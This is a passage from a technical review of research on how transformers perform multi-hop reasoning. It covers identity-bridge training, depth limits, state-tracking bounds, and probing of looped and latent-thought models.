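Another small change to the training data lets models answer two-hop questions, but apparently by creating a shortcut. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained models on facts that lead from a subject a to a bridge b, and from b to an answer c. The models could not answer questions that went from a to c. The researchers then added examples in which the model repeats b, which they call an identity bridge. With these examples, the models answered almost every two-hop question correctly without having seen one in training, provided each subject had only one first-hop relation.

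The same change helped a one-layer model that adds up the vectors of its input tokens and applies a single matrix. Such a model can't perform one lookup and then another. To see how it succeeds, suppose that each row below gives a token's preference for its own bridge and its own answer:

b: (1, 1)

a: (1, x)

The identity examples require the first 1 for b, and the second-hop facts require the second. The first-hop facts require the 1 for a. No training example sets x, the direct link from the subject to the answer. Gradient descent on this kind of model favours solutions with a small nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. For x between 0 and 1, the norm is

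√(5 − 2x + x²)

It falls from about 2.24 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, so the solution with the direct link has the lower value. At x = 1 the two rows are identical, so the model has copied the bridge's scores to the subject. Without the identity examples, b's score for itself is also free, and setting both free numbers to 0 gives a value no higher than setting both to 1. For the full one-layer problem, with one relation per hop and under some further assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that the model answers two-hop questions correctly if and only if its training data include identity examples.

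A direct link should be less accurate when a subject has several first-hop relations, because the subject alone then points to several answers. Accuracy did fall as the number of relations rose from one to nine. The drop was similar in the one-layer model, in GPT-2, and in small models built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the deeper models used the same method, but their output scores for single tokens also showed a direct preference for the answer.

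Smaller starting weights or a stronger penalty on large weights restored much of GPT-2's accuracy. In these models, the vector for a subject and its first relation moved closer to the vector for the bridge entity, as expected if the models had begun to compose the facts. So the same data can lead to different solutions, depending on how strongly training discourages complicated ones.

Lin and colleagues found signs of direct links in pretrained models too. They fine-tuned models on single facts, then left the first relation out of the question, for example by asking in which city a novel was born instead of in which city its author was born. The probability of the author's birthplace rose most when the model had learned to answer the full question. This is consistent with a shortcut, but a model might also infer that the question means the author and then take both hops.

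### Two-hop questions after a trillion tokens of training

Ordinary text contains questions of varying difficulty, which might teach a model to compose facts without a special curriculum. Allen-Zhu (2025) tested this in *Physics of Language Models* by training 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one to two trillion tokens of web text. The 8-billion-parameter runs cost roughly $100,000 each.

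The test prompt listed the birth years of three people, then said only that each of three more people shared a birth year with someone on the list. The model had to give the birth year of one of the second three. Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Every model scored within five points of this except the 8-billion-parameter transformers, which reached about 50%. Allowing for lucky guesses, they combined the statements in about a quarter of cases. Most of this advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated text into the prompt. On one-hop questions with no added text, every model scored at least 99%.

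The prompt stated all the facts, so missing knowledge can't explain the result, and the test provides little evidence about how well models combine facts stored in their weights. The largest models had 32 layers, so depth is also an unlikely cause. A likelier one is that predicting ordinary text seldom rewards this skill. Larger models with more training can acquire it, as the perfect two-hop scores on invented names in *ImplicitHop* show. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple reasoning examples from an early phase of pretraining.

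### How depth limits the number of steps

A transformer can sometimes follow a chain of D links in fewer than D layers. Suppose the text contains a→b, b→c, c→d and d→e. One layer can join the first two links into a→c at one position and the last two into c→e at another. The next layer can join these into a→e. This is staged computation, but its intermediate results are longer links, so a researcher looking for b, c and d to appear in turn could miss it.

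Muşat proves a lower limit on the number of layers L for chains of this kind:

L ≥ log₃(2D)

A chain of five links needs at least three layers, and a chain of 100 links needs at least five. The logarithm has base 3 because in each layer a position can extend its stretch of the chain at both ends, at most tripling its length. The proof assumes that one position can attend to another only if they already share some information, and that it then receives everything the other position holds. Real attention heads can pass on only part of what they read, so a trained model may need more layers. Muşat's models for three-link chains used four heads in succession, although three would have been enough.

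Some tasks are harder to divide up. He and colleagues treat one pass through a transformer as a circuit with a fixed number of layers and gates that can count. They assume that the model's numerical precision grows only logarithmically with input length and that the circuit's size grows polynomially. They also make the standard assumption that such circuits can't compute everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can. Under these assumptions, no single pass can do noticeably better than guessing on long enough sequences of moves from A5, the set in which counting moves gives no information about the result.

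The theorem doesn't say how long is long enough, so the researchers measured how far small transformers could get. They gave the models the correct running result at every position during training:

| Layers | Moves tracked correctly |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

An eight-layer model can't process 110 moves at one per layer, so it must combine several moves in each layer. It can group them because (g₁g₂)(g₃g₄) gives the same result as working from left to right. Depth still limits how many moves a model can process, since for each depth that number levelled off however long the input was.

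Training often sets a tighter limit than depth. In another experiment, models succeeded when they wrote down an intermediate result after every move, but stayed at chance when they wrote one only every second move or less often. Four layers should easily be enough to combine two or more moves between written results, since a model of that depth could track about 30 moves when trained with denser targets.

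Large models also fall short of what their depth allows. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters the same problem stated in words, with 4 to 16 moves. Without written reasoning, none scored above 3%. The models did no better when the order of the moves didn't matter, so the theoretical limit for A5 can't be the reason.

### Models that reuse layers

A model can get more steps from the same layers by running them repeatedly. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) trained such a model to decide whether one point in a graph can be reached from another. An attention mask let each point read only from its direct neighbours, so information could travel just one hop per repetition. Accuracy stayed at chance when there were too few repetitions for the number of hops, and became nearly perfect once there were enough. The model was clearly computing in stages, but the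 mask forced it to. On two tasks without such a mask, accuracy rose gradually with the number of repetitions.

Chen's model learned from the final answer alone. Adding a training signal at every repetition made larger versions worse at graphs deeper than those in training. Muşat's result may differ because the training targets there were the correct intermediate items, while Chen's added signal required the full answer after each repetition. A model can't yet have the information to answer a six-hop question after two repetitions, so that signal may reward guessing.

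### Models that feed back hidden states

Latent-thought models feed a hidden vector back in as the next input, whereas chain-of-thought models feed back a written word. In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained five versions of a four-layer transformer on problems with 3 to 6 hops and tested them on problems with 7 to 12. Each problem described a network of one-way links and asked which of two points could be reached from a starting point.

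All the versions did reasonably well on the shorter problems, but they used different methods. The correct point tended to have fewer incoming links, and the version that answered at once and the one that received only meaningless pause tokens both relied heavily on this clue. The version with a written chain of thought used a similar clue to choose its first step, and did worst on the longer problems. The two latent-thought versions depended much less on such clues and did best, although their training included no intermediate steps.

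The researchers studied one latent-thought version more closely, in which the answer could depend only on six fed-back vectors. They changed links at a chosen distance from the start so that the other point became the correct answer, then copied a single vector from the changed problem into the original run. Copying an early vector was enough to switch the answer when the changed links were near the start, but only later vectors worked for links farther away. This is good evidence that the model searches outwards from the start. But it doesn't take exactly one hop per vector, since six vectors could handle up to 12 hops, and accuracy barely changed with five or seven vectors.

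CODI, another latent-thought method, trains a model to match the hidden state of a version that writes out its steps. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, applied it to a three-layer transformer and calculations of the form

s_t = s_(t−1) · x_t + 1 (mod 50)

where mod 50 means keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 3, 4 and 7, the results are 3, then 13, then 42. With two or three hops, the intermediate results were decodable from the model's six latent vectors. With four hops or more, only the last one or two were, even when the calculation had 31 hops.

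The arithmetic makes many of the earlier results unnecessary. For example, multiplying by 25 gives 0 or 25 modulo 50, depending only on whether the previous result was even or odd. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50, so multiplying by them erases some information about earlier steps. When the researchers replaced 50 with a prime number such as 41, no input erased any information. Accuracy then dropped sharply on long calculations, and the researchers could no longer decode even the last intermediate result. The model apparently did well on long calculations only when it could ignore much of what came before.

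In the two-hop case, a probe could read the intermediate result from all six latent vectors, but the model did not depend on them equally. Liang and Pan altered the second input, then restored activations from the original run one at a time. Restoring the first or second latent vector recovered about 70% to 80% of the answers, while restoring any of the last four recovered none. This test alone exaggerates the difference, because the unrestored vectors still carried the wrong result. When the answer position could read from only one vector, any of the first four preserved most of the accuracy. The fifth and sixth did not help in either test.

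Cheng and Zhang cite two 2026 studies that also distinguish between whether a pattern can be read and what effect it has. Patterns resembling a search did not always influence the answer, and they appeared even in models that don't feed back hidden states.
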